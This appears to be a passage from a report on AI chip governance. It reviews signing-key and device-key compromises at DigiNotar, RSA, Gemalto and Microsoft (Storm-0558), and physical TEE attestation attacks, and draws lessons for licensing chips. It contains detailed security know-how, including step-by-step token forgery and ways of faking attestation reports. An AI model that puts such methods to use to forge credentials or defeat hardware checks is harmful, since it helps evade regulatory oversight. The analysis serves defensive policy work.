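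DigiNotar, a small Dutch company, sold website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real site. Browsers trusted many certification authorities like DigiNotar, and any of them could issue a certificate for any site. An imitation of Google with a false DigiNotar certificate could therefore pass as the real site in a browser in Iran.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the Dutch security company Fox-IT's investigation report, traces the intrusion. The intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved through its office network, and by 1 July had reached the separate part of the network that held the certificate servers. The first false certificate dates from 10 July.

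DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM) in a physically secure room. The intruder could use them there, through the compromised servers, without copying them. The module would sign only when staff had activated a key with a smartcard, but DigiNotar had no records of when they had done so. Some servers were signing revocation lists automatically, so their keys must have been active and potentially available to the intruder. One smartcard, for certificates used in shop payments, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

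On 19 July DigiNotar's staff repaired a routine check that compared the certificates issued with the company's office records, and discovered that the two did not match. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find, hired a security firm, and believed by the end of July that it had contained the problem. It did not tell the public or the government, although its contract with the government required it to report serious incidents.

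DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered all addresses ending in google.com. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) dates the certificate's active use to 4–29 August. The attackers probably corrupted the internet's address directories to redirect people trying to reach Google to the attackers' machines. The false certificate made the connection look secure, and the attackers could read the traffic or collect passwords.

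Many browsers queried DigiNotar's server to check whether the certificate was still valid. The server flagged only certificates that DigiNotar had revoked, so it did not flag this one. It logged the requests, though, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues used the log to identify 298,140 internet addresses affected by the attack, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several people can share an address and some older browsers did not send such requests.

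The attack became public on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in. A user in Iran wrote on a Google support forum that the Chrome browser had refused to open Gmail. Google had built an extra check into Chrome for certificates on its own sites, and the DigiNotar certificate failed it. Most other websites had no such protection.

Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates but warned that there could be more, because the intruder had full control of the servers that stored the logs and someone had tampered with the logs. DigiNotar's software might also have been able to create false certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. Authorities revoke certificates by serial number, so a list of revoked numbers could not reliably distinguish false certificates from genuine ones. Browser makers had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether.

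### The Dutch government's dependence

DigiNotar also issued certificates for the Dutch government's websites and for communication between government computers, under a separate hierarchy with the government's own root. The government's computer emergency team believed the intruder had not reached that part of the company, and asked browser makers to keep trusting these certificates. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, agreed to exempt them. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains that the government withdrew its assessment after an audit, so Mozilla ended the exemption within the same week.

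The government now had to replace its certificates before its citizens' computers rejected them. DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) reports that most government websites came close to a blackout. CIO's *Dutch government struggles to deal with DigiNotar hack* reports that interior minister Piet Hein Donner was more concerned about automated exchanges between computers, because withdrawing the certificates immediately could block them and replacing their certificates would take longer than replacing the websites' certificates.

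Microsoft released an update that made Windows reject all of DigiNotar's certificates, but at the Dutch government's request it delayed the update in the Netherlands by a week (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's Response to the DigiNotar Compromise*). Dutch users, who were the most likely to encounter DigiNotar's certificates, therefore got the update last.

The Dutch state's internal auditors later examined the government's response. Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, found that the government had no list of which public bodies held DigiNotar certificates and had to compile one during the crisis. It also did not know what those bodies used the certificates for. On 3 September it took over management of DigiNotar's certificate business without being sure it had the legal authority to do so.

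The interior ministry planned a gradual move to other suppliers, but the telecommunications regulator, OPTA, canceled DigiNotar's registration on 14 September. This forced DigiNotar to revoke all of its qualified certificates, which people used for signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. Some of those affected, including other government bodies, sued OPTA. Hoogstraaten and colleagues record that DigiNotar's government certificates were revoked on 28 September and most of the others on 1 November. The tax administration's certificates were exempt because it had taken extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk.

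### Could a chip regulator do the same?

One reply to Gutmann is that browser makers did remove DigiNotar, and the web kept working. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month, but Dirkx found that government services ultimately suffered no major disruption. The government replaced its certificates in a few weeks, even though it had no inventory of them and no plan. Dirkx attributes this partly to luck. The danger to the certificates became clear on a Friday, which left a weekend for the most urgent work, and officials had recently practiced for such a crisis.

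The removal also had advantages that Verisign lacked in 2010. A few companies controlled the software that checked certificates and could change it on their users' computers. Computerwoche's *Microsoft patches SSL security threat* reports that Windows Vista and later versions fetched a new list of trusted authorities every seven days, while Windows XP needed a security patch. Microsoft still needed a second update, announced in *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (2011), to block six more DigiNotar certificates, which two other authorities had also signed. Users had no reason to resist these updates, since a false certificate could only harm them. DigiNotar's customers could buy new certificates from other authorities that browsers already trusted.

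A chip regulator could not count on any of this. Owners with forged licenses would avoid any update that replaced the stolen key, and Petrie's 2025 design allows no such update. Honest owners would have no other authority to turn to unless the designers had built in a second key from the start.

Revocation would therefore require chips that enforce it even against their owners' wishes, and a way for honest users to keep working while they switch to the new key. A revocation that owners could ignore would, like Realtek's, inconvenience nobody and stop nothing. If the switch interrupted honest users' work, the regulator would come under pressure to delay revocation, possibly from its own government, which might by then be running public services on licensed chips.

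Licenses have an advantage over drivers because they don't need to last. Verisign had to consider years of genuine Realtek drivers that people still used. If a chip's license lasts only a week or two, the regulator can issue the next one under a new key and let the old one expire, as long as the chip accepts both keys during the change. If each license named its chip, as in Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator would also know which chips needed new licenses, whereas the Dutch government had to search for its certificates.

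The chipmaker's firmware key is more like Realtek's. Every chip in use would hold firmware signed with it, and a chip that strictly enforced a revocation would reject its own firmware the next time it started. Before revoking the key, the chipmaker would have to re-sign that firmware with a new key and get every honest owner to install it. Until then, the chips would still accept firmware signed by the thief.

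## Device keys taken from the maker or from the device

Attackers in the Stuxnet and DigiNotar cases misused company keys, each of which could sign any number of programs or website certificates. A stolen device key lets a thief impersonate only that device, so device keys are mainly worth stealing in bulk. Thieves can look for them at the company that made the devices, as intruders apparently did at the security company RSA in 2011. They can also intercept the keys on their way to the customer, as British and American intelligence reportedly did with SIM card keys. Or they can extract the key from a device they already have, as researchers did with server processors in 2025.

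### The seeds of RSA's login tokens

RSA's SecurID token is a small device that displays a new number every 30 to 60 seconds. Employees type the number and a PIN to log in to their company's network. SiliconANGLE (2011) reported that about 30,000 organizations were using some 40 million tokens.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explained the calculation in a blog post, *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011). Each token contains a clock and a secret number K, commonly called its seed. The token displays H(K, T), where H is a hash function and T is the current time. The company's server looks up which token the employee carries, finds that token's seed in a database, and does the same calculation. If the numbers match and the PIN is correct, the employee gets in.

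Unlike someone checking a digital signature, a SecurID server needs the secret itself, called a seed. Every seed therefore exists in at least two places, and anyone who copies the server's database of seeds can produce the same numbers as the tokens.

RSA might have had further copies of the seeds. Bellovin did not know how the company handled them, but he gave two reasons a maker might keep them. The factory has to record which seed went into which token so that the customer can receive a matching database. A customer that loses this database locks out all its users, so the maker might also offer to store a backup.

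Alternatively, the maker could calculate each seed from the token's serial number and one master secret. It would then need no database of seeds, but a thief with the master secret could calculate the seed of any token whose serial number he knew. Bellovin thought changing the master secret every day would help, since a thief who stole one day's secret could calculate seeds only for tokens made that day. But if the maker kept old master secrets to help customers who had lost their databases, it would have trouble storing them offline, because some customer would always need one.

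On 17 March 2011 RSA announced that an intruder had entered its systems and extracted information. In *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*, RSA told customers that the information would not allow a successful direct attack on them but could weaken SecurID "as part of a broader attack". It did not say what the information was.

That warning would fit a theft of seeds, because a thief who had them would still need to find out which token a particular employee carried and get the employee's PIN. Bellovin, however, thought RSA was too sophisticated to have left its seeds exposed, and worried more about the source code of the software that customers used to manage their tokens.

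A broader attack came within about ten weeks. In *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), dated 28 May, Bellovin discussed press reports of an attack on Lockheed Martin, a large American defense contractor, and argued that the incident showed the danger of a security company keeping such details to itself. RSA confirmed on 2 June that attackers had used the stolen information against Lockheed, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). The attack seems to have failed. In *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee that October, RSA's chairman, Coviello (2011), said he knew of only one attack on another organization that had involved the stolen information, and that the target had reported it as unsuccessful.

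A token cannot receive data, so an employee could get a new seed only by getting a new token. Coviello said that RSA was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have", according to *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011). But SecureIDNews' *RSA answers questions regarding security breach* (2011) describes the formal offer as meant for customers with concentrated groups of users, typically companies protecting intellectual property. Companies that had given tokens to the general public could instead get additional checks on suspicious logins.

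Lockheed was by then mailing out 45,000 new tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*, and RSA had still not said exactly what it had lost. RSA's offer to replace tokens strongly suggests that the intruder took seeds, because new tokens would not repair flaws in stolen source code. But RSA presented the offer as a way to restore customers' confidence, which it might have wanted to do even if no seeds were taken.

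RSA had the advantage of detecting the attack while it was in progress. Coviello cited a Verizon report in which outsiders had alerted the victim in 86% of the breaches studied. Even so, RSA's customers spent nearly three months using tokens whose seeds a thief might have had, and then had to replace them by hand. AI chips with a compromised secret in their circuitry would pose the same problem, but replacing them would cost much more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

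### SIM card keys in transit

A SIM card also shares a secret with the computers that check it. The manufacturer writes a key into the card and gives a copy to the phone company. When the phone connects, the network confirms that the two keys match, and the phone and network then encrypt their communications. Phone companies usually buy the cards with the keys already loaded, so the manufacturer must send a file of keys with each batch.

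The Intercept (2015) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had been collecting these files. Its evidence was secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the documents, the agencies read the email of people at phone companies and SIM manufacturers to find the files. Many manufacturers sent the files by email or ordinary file transfer, with weak encryption or occasionally none.

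In one two-week trial in early 2010, GCHQ searched the email of 130 people and found nearly 8,000 keys that it could match to specific phones. In another, six email addresses yielded 85,000 keys. GCHQ had collected 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia by June, and it had automated the search. The Intercept put the total for the three months the statistics covered in the millions. The method failed against Pakistani networks, and GCHQ's analysts thought those networks might have been sending their keys more securely.

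One of the targets was Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM manufacturer, which produced about two billion cards a year for some 450 phone companies. GCHQ claimed to have planted malware on several of Gemalto's computers and wrote on one slide, "we believe we have their entire network".

Gemalto (2015) replied six days after the article and accepted that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened". In June 2010 it had caught someone spying on the office network at one of its French sites, and in July it had found forged emails, apparently from Gemalto, that carried malware to a phone company. It had been unable to identify the attackers, but it said they had reached only its office networks, which did not hold SIM keys, and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale.

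Gemalto also disputed how much of the operation concerned its own products. It said it had never sold cards to four of the twelve phone companies named in the documents, including the Somali one. By its reading of one GCHQ table, SIM suppliers had sent only 38 of 1,719 exchanges containing keys, about 2%. Gemalto said it had used a secure transfer system as standard since before 2010, with rare exceptions.

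Android Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* reports that several security researchers thought Gemalto had greatly understated the attack. There was reason to doubt the company's account, because it had spent less than a week investigating events four or five years old, and its conclusion that the intruders had gone no further rested largely on having detected nothing further. Its point about the GCHQ table is stronger, because the figures are the agencies' own, and Gemalto was well placed to know whether the Somali phone company had ever been a customer. But both points suggest only that many of the stolen keys came from elsewhere in the industry, not that the agencies stole fewer of them.

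Gemalto and its critics also disagreed about what the keys could be used for. Gemalto said they would let an eavesdropper listen only to older, second-generation phones, and that most second-generation SIM cards in the targeted countries were prepaid and lasted three to six months. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had told The Intercept that spies could get around second-generation security without the keys and would need them mainly for newer networks.

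Both sides agreed that the agencies had aimed at keys in transit. A manufacturer could therefore have guarded its own records perfectly and still lost keys, because it had to send copies to its customers. The customers' copies were at risk too. The Intercept mentions an earlier report that Australia's signals intelligence agency had taken 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian phone company. In the versions of Petrie's security blocks that share a secret with the licensing authority, the factory would likewise have to send the authority a copy of each secret.

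The alleged thieves were friendly governments. Gemalto was a Dutch company whose largest market was the United States, and the US government had given it a $175 million contract to make covers for electronic passports. If chips worked only with a license, a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to try to steal the chipmaker's keys, and the chipmaker's own government might try as well.

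### Attestation keys extracted from server processors

Companies that rent computers in the cloud often want to hide their data from the operator. Processors from Intel and AMD therefore offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the operating system should not be able to read or alter. The processor signs an attestation that a program is running inside this area, and the customer checks it before sending any data. Nvidia's AI chips have a similar feature called Confidential Computing.

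In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik, LLC published an attack on these protections. *TEE.fail*, a summary of the work (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), reports that their equipment cost less than $1,000 and that hobbyists could buy it secondhand. An earlier group had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which the server's owner already has.

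Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version of the equipment fit in a 17-inch briefcase and that the attack takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a later forum review, gives the time as about fifteen minutes.

In the most serious result, the researchers took a server that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and extracted the key that certifies its attestation keys. They could then certify attestation keys of their own and sign any report they wanted. In one test they signed a report with nonsensical details about the software, and it still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. A forger can do this on a different machine, even one without an Intel processor, so, as Goodin notes, a chip from another manufacturer could pass as one with Intel's protections.

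The researchers also defeated Nvidia's Confidential Computing without extracting a key from any Nvidia chip. Nvidia's attestation report shows that a genuine chip is running with its protections on, but not that the chip belongs to the computer the customer is using. The researchers therefore presented a real report from a GPU in a different computer, together with a forged Intel attestation, and ran AI programs with no protection. They point out that an attacker would not need to own a GPU. Nvidia offers Confidential Computing on its H100, H200, B100 and B200 chips.

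On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted keys belonging to a program inside the protected area. This is a lesser result than forging the processor's own attestation reports, which other researchers have since done. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a 2026 attack that forged AMD's reports with a 100% success rate and no physical access.

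### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings but said such physical attacks were outside their threat models, meaning the attacks a product is meant to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls would reduce the risk to its GPUs.

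Part of the reason is speed and cost. Earlier Intel processors protected a small amount of memory with a stronger form of encryption, but using it for the terabyte or so of memory in a modern server would slow the machine considerably. Intel told Goodin that full protection would involve "significant trade-offs" in the cost of ownership. It also told the researchers that an update could not change the encryption in existing processors.

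AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes, released in December 2025, for another attack that required physical access. AMD said this attack was also outside its threat model, but provided the fixes as an additional layer of defense.

The makers' position is defensible for a customer of a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and has a reputation to protect. But some buyers wanted a TEE because they did not trust whoever had the machine, and the makers did not always make the exclusion clear. Goodin found Nvidia claiming that its technology protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers". A chip regulator would be in the same position as those buyers, because the chip's owner, whom the license is supposed to restrain, would have physical access to the chip.

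### Bulk theft and one-by-one extraction

A theft from a maker's records can expose the key of every device in them, and stealing a million keys takes about as much work as stealing a thousand. Physical extraction normally takes separate work on each device, and the thief has to get hold of the devices first. That would have been a more serious obstacle for someone who wanted to log in as 45,000 Lockheed employees than it would be for a company that wanted to falsify reports from 10,000 of its own chips. At fifteen minutes per chip, one person could extract the company's keys in 2,500 hours, a little over a year of full-time work, not counting the time to open the servers.

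Extracting keys from AI chips would probably take longer, because their memory is in the same package as the processor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says this makes the connection between them very difficult to tap. The TEE.fail attack relied on separate memory modules that plug into the server.

An attacker doesn't have to extract a key from every device if a single key can be used to authenticate others. The Intel result was so serious because the extracted key could certify any number of new attestation keys. Secret Network, a blockchain service that the researchers also attacked, had a similar weakness. Its participating computers all held the same master key inside their protected areas, so the researchers got the key to the whole network's confidential data by breaking into one of them.

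A checker can limit this by checking both which device signed each report and whether the signature is valid. After the attack, some affected services began accepting only computers in known cloud facilities, or particular processors on an approved list. If a regulator expected one report from every registered chip, an owner could not use a key taken from one chip to report for the others. A report borrowed from someone else's chip, as in the Nvidia attack, would also fail because it would identify the wrong chip. The regulator might still accept false reports for the chip whose key the owner had extracted.

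The regulator also could not rely on anyone to report the theft. RSA noticed an intruder, and Gemalto noticed two suspicious incidents, though it didn't know who was behind them. But when an owner extracts a key from his own chip, there is no separate victim to notice it.

### Generating keys on the chip

RSA's and Gemalto's customers needed copies of the devices' secrets because their computers used the same secrets to check the devices. A chip with a public and a private key can be checked without such copies. In the factory, the chip generates the private key with its own random number generator, calculates the matching public key, and sends out only the public key. The manufacturer records the public key next to the chip's serial number and signs a certificate for it.

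To check on the chip later, a regulator sends it a nonce. The chip signs the nonce together with its report, so the owner cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

Someone who stole the manufacturer's records, or intercepted the list on its way to the regulator, would get only public keys, which cannot be used to sign anything. An intelligence agency could not compel the manufacturer to hand over private keys, because the manufacturer would never have had them.

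The manufacturer would still have to protect the key it uses to sign the chips' certificates. A thief who had it could generate keys on a laptop and certify them as belonging to genuine chips. But the thief could not impersonate existing chips, and independent lists of the kind Petrie and Aarne propose would expose the fake ones. The manufacturer could also keep this one key in a hardware security module (HSM), whereas a SIM manufacturer has to send secrets out with every batch.

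The method also depends on the chip generating its key securely. A dishonest designer could build in a random number generator whose output the designer can predict, or a hidden way to read the key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists secure key generation among the difficulties when one country has to rely on chips designed in another. It suggests checking the hardware by taking apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and comparing the circuits under a microscope with the declared design.

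None of this protects the key once the owner has the chip. The chip needs its private key to sign reports, so the key has to be inside it, and the owner can spend as long as he likes trying to extract it. TEE.fail extracted the Intel key from a server the researchers had physical access to, and the attack would have worked even if Intel had never had a copy.

Better hardware would make keys harder to extract, but existing hardware has a discouraging record. A hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that researchers had broken the protections of every hardware security module they had obtained. Nvidia's AI chips have no separate module of this kind and rely on a processor that also performs other functions.

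The paper therefore sets a lower standard, under which the owner should be unable to read or overwrite the key without leaving evidence. Unless the chips are fully tamper-proof, inspectors would have to visit at random and look for signs of tampering. TEE.fail would be hard for them to detect because, according to Goodin, the attacker has to connect the equipment only once. Inspectors who arrived a week later might find an ordinary server with nothing attached.

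## Microsoft's stolen signing key and Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, intruders read the email of senior American officials by forging login credentials that Microsoft's servers accepted. They signed the forgeries with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and had planned to retire in March 2021. Because of a mistake in the software that checked signatures, the key could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for companies and governments, whereas a stolen RSA seed let a thief imitate only one token.

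The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel of officials and private security experts, gathered evidence from 20 organizations, including Microsoft, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft called the intruders Storm-0558, and the Board describes them as a group affiliated with the Chinese government. Google has linked the group to the 2011 theft from RSA.

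### How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity server uses a private key to sign a token, a short statement of who the user is, and gives it to the user's browser. The browser sends the token to the mail server, which checks the signature with a public key and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the private key can therefore forge a token for any user (Microsoft, 2023).

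Microsoft ran one identity system for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail addresses, and another, now called Entra ID, for companies and government agencies. Each system had its own keys. The 2016 key belonged to the consumer system, so it should not have opened a State Department mailbox.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how the separation failed. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one shared list because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. An application using the list had to check that the signature was valid and that the key came from the right system for that account. Microsoft's documentation described both checks, but its software library performed only the first. When Microsoft's mail developers switched to the shared list in 2022, they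 assumed that the library performed both checks and added none of their own.

After that, the attack took only a few steps.

1. The intruders wrote a token naming an employee of the organization they wanted to spy on, and signed it with the stolen consumer key.
2. They presented the token to Outlook Web Access, the version of the mail service that people use in a browser.
3. The mail software found the matching public key in the shared list and confirmed that the signature was valid. It did not check whether a consumer key was allowed to vouch for an enterprise account.
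4. The server issued the intruders an access token for the mailbox. Because of a second flaw, they could exchange this token for a new one and so keep renewing their access.
5. Their scripts downloaded messages and attachments.

The theft of the key and the missing check were separate failures. If the check had been in place, the thief could still have read personal mail, but not the mail of any government department. The missing check would have harmed no one outside Microsoft if the key had not been stolen.

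Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered that the key worked on enterprise accounts, but speculates that the group found out by trial and error. If the group took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, the key became far more valuable the following year, when the mail developers changed their software in a way that let it open enterprise mail.

### Why a 2016 key still worked in 2023

Companies limit the damage from undetected theft by replacing, or rotating, their keys on a schedule. Microsoft had automated rotation in its enterprise system and intended to do the same for its consumer system, which was more than 20 years old. Meanwhile, staff rotated the consumer keys by hand, infrequently. In 2021 the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys.

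Microsoft also missed the March 2021 date for retiring the 2016 key because improving the consumer system's security was unexpectedly difficult. It had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about old keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys manually, finished automating the rotation, or set up such an alert.

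In July 2023 Microsoft described the stolen key as inactive. Its own systems were no longer supposed to sign new tokens with the key, but its servers still accepted tokens that someone else had signed with it.

Microsoft's decision to stop rotating keys is understandable but hard to defend. Customers notice an outage immediately, whereas an old key causes no trouble until someone misuses it. A chip regulator would be tempted to do the same, since a mistake in replacing a license key could stop honest owners' chips from working. After one such mistake, officials might well prefer to leave the next key in place.

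### Detection by a customer

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and named Big Yellow Taxi. The rule checked a log of every access to the department's mailboxes for departures from the usual pattern. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

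State had the log only because it paid for a premium version of Microsoft's service. Few, if any, of the other victims had it. Any that did might still have missed the intruders, since the Board heard that few organizations studied this very large log in detail. State had built its rules on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access.

The earliest known use of the forged tokens was on 15 May, a month before the State Department noticed. The intrusion may have started earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days.

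Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen genuine passwords or tokens from employees' devices. On its advice, British investigators spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as they could. Microsoft discovered only on 26 June that its identity system had never issued the intruders' tokens, and that a consumer key had signed them.

This mismatch made the rest of the investigation easier. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so analysts could search the company's records for that combination and attribute every match to the intruders. If the group had stolen an enterprise key instead, its tokens would have looked much more like genuine ones.

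The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's own statement that Microsoft discovered the key's role two days later. Microsoft gives later dates. It says it closed the renewal flaw on 26 June and blocked enterprise tokens signed with the stolen key on 27 June. By 29 June it had replaced the key and revoked every other consumer signing key that had been valid at the time, and on 3 July it blocked tokens already issued for the affected personal accounts. By this account, Microsoft protected government mailboxes within about a day of identifying the key and finished the work within a week.

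### The Commerce Department and other victims

Microsoft eventually identified 22 organizations whose email the group had accessed, along with 503 personal accounts of people connected to them. At least 391 of those accounts were in the United States. The organizations included three think tanks and four foreign government bodies. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and it had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

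These numbers are small for a key that could open almost any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets carefully to reduce the risk of detection. The group seems to have been interested in American policy toward China. The first compromised accounts that the State Department found included those of staff preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing, and the group also read the mail of the American ambassador to China.

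The group also breached the Commerce Department, which administers US export controls on AI chips, and got into the mailbox of its secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board does not mention export controls or describe what the group took from the department. Still, a foreign intelligence operation had already targeted an agency likely to have a part in licensing chips, and the intruders reached it through a supplier's key.

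Commerce learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft's first reports dated the theft of the department's data to 21 June, but later records showed that the group had first gained access on 6 June. The department could not check this itself because it had not bought the premium logs, and when Microsoft switched them on, they recorded only later activity. Microsoft shared some of its own records, but they were incomplete. By the time the Board reported, Microsoft had stopped charging extra for detailed security logs.

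A regulator with a well-guarded license key could be exposed in the same way. Suppose it kept the key in a hardware security module (HSM), but its employees logged in to the licensing system through a commercial identity service. An intruder with that service's signing key could log in as an employee and use the HSM to sign licenses.

### Forty-six hypotheses

Microsoft has not established how the group obtained the key. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer that calculated it from the public key. For each hypothesis, a team tried to show how the theft could have happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would now notice it if it did. The work was still going on nine months later.

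Suspicion centers on an earlier intrusion. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, which made technology for mobile networks. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's computer. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login without detecting the compromise, and the group captured a login token and used it to enter Microsoft's network. Between April and August 2021, the group looked for documents about Microsoft's cloud and identity systems.

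Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion to the stolen key. But Storm-0558's interest in identity systems is consistent with stealing signing keys, and Microsoft knows of no other time the group entered its corporate network.

In an explanation published on 6 September 2023, Microsoft said that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, for engineers to examine. Software should have removed the signing key from the dump but failed because of a timing error. Staff then moved the dump to a debugging system on the corporate network, where security scans missed the key. The compromised engineer's account had access to that system. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs showing the theft, but called this the most probable explanation and said that its technical investigation was over.

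Microsoft's explanation was well received. The Stack's *A powerful key was stolen from one of the world's largest companies* quotes Jake Williams, a former US National Security Agency (NSA) employee, as saying that Microsoft had "reset the bar" for transparency. Computer Weekly reported the explanation as something Microsoft had discovered.

Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realized soon after publication that its account was inaccurate, and told the Board in November 2023. It corrected the post publicly on 12 March 2024, more than six months after publishing it and after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft also corrected its description of the timing error, which could have affected whether a dump left the secure environment but not whether the dump contained the key.

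Microsoft told the Board that the mistakes were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found and fixed the cause could not judge the remaining risk. A company that doesn't know how it lost a key also doesn't know whether someone could take another key the same way. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

Microsoft still thinks the key most likely left the secure environment through operational errors and the group found it through the engineer's account. If so, an HSM would probably have prevented the theft, because the key would never have been in the memory of an ordinary computer. If an insider copied the key in 2016, the remedy might be quite different.

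Microsoft could replace its keys without first establishing how the stolen one was taken. It issued new ones from its enterprise system, which it considered safer, and could replace them again if that proved wrong. A chipmaker that builds the public half of a license key into its circuits could choose a key only once for each generation of chips. After an unexplained theft, it would have to choose the next generation's key without knowing whether the thief could get that one too.

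### Key practices at other cloud companies

The Cyber Safety Review Board asked the major American cloud companies how they protected their identity systems. Its descriptions rely on what the companies told it, but they suggest that Microsoft's weaknesses were avoidable. At least one large provider already used each practice the Board recommended.

Where it can, Google records the credentials it issues in a database and checks them against that record when someone presents them. The Board calls these credentials stateful tokens. A forged token would fail the check even if its signature were valid, because Google never issued it. Google shortened how long credentials stay valid if it can't check them this way, and it automated key rotation wherever possible.

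Amazon and Oracle limit how much a single key can do. Oracle requires each customer to sign requests with its own key pair. Amazon gives each user or role a separate secret and derives more limited signing keys from it. Each signature approves one specific action, so a thief who intercepts a signed request can at most repeat that action. At Microsoft, one key could sign tokens for all consumer accounts and, because of the missing check, for enterprise accounts too.

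The Board also suggested putting proprietary data into genuine tokens. A forger who didn't know about the data would leave it out, which would expose the forgery, although the Board warned that a careful forger might notice and copy it. To help investigators, the Board wanted companies to log all access to signing keys and keep the logs for as long as a key was in use and at least two years after it expired.

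The Board found that existing US security requirements for cloud services left gaps in key management and in the issuing of tokens. A supplier could therefore hold the necessary government approval without following the practices that would have stopped this attack. Security rules for a licensing authority or a chipmaker's signing system would have to be more specific.

Microsoft had meanwhile promised to handle its signing keys without human involvement, store them in HSMs, protect them in memory and rotate them more often. Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) stated that keys for its public and US government clouds were now stored in HSMs and rotated automatically. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) added that the consumer signing service had moved to confidential virtual machines, which run in trusted execution environments (TEEs). Later figures come from Microsoft's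 summary of its November 2025 report.

| Recommended practice | Microsoft at the time of the attack | Changes Microsoft has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, automatic key rotation | Manual rotation, stopped in 2021 | Automatic rotation with no human involvement by September 2024 |
| Isolated key storage | Too little protection for consumer keys | Keys in HSMs by September 2024; about 95% of enterprise signing machines moved to confidential computing by November 2025 |
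| Separate keys for separate customers | One key for all consumer accounts | Narrower keys for "many key types" by November 2025 |
| Checking tokens against a record | Servers accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued | High coverage for critical tokens by November 2025 |
| One standard library for checking tokens | Several libraries with different checks | Share of enterprise tokens for Microsoft's own applications checked by standard software: 73% in September 2024, 90% in April 2025, over 94% in November 2025 |
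| Proprietary data that exposes forgeries | No effective detection of forged tokens | In limited use in September 2024 |
| Long-lasting logs | No logs that could show how or when the theft occurred | At least two years of identity-system logs, covering the life of current keys, by September 2024 |

These are Microsoft's own figures. The Board had recommended that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) check each year which of the practices the major providers followed and publish the results. Joyce, who served on the Board while he was the NSA's director of cybersecurity, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security. In its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), Microsoft lists three objectives of its wider security program as having reached their targets, three as nearly complete and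 twelve as having made significant progress.

The changes also work better together. If the group stole the key in mid-2021, the theft went undiscovered for about two years, so a two-year log might only just have captured it. With monthly rotation, a key stolen then would have stopped working long before 2023, and investigators would mostly need recent records.

The physical attacks on TEEs that researchers published in 2025 are less of a threat to Microsoft's signing machines, because the machines run in data centers that the company controls.

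### Withdrawing a key from an offline chip

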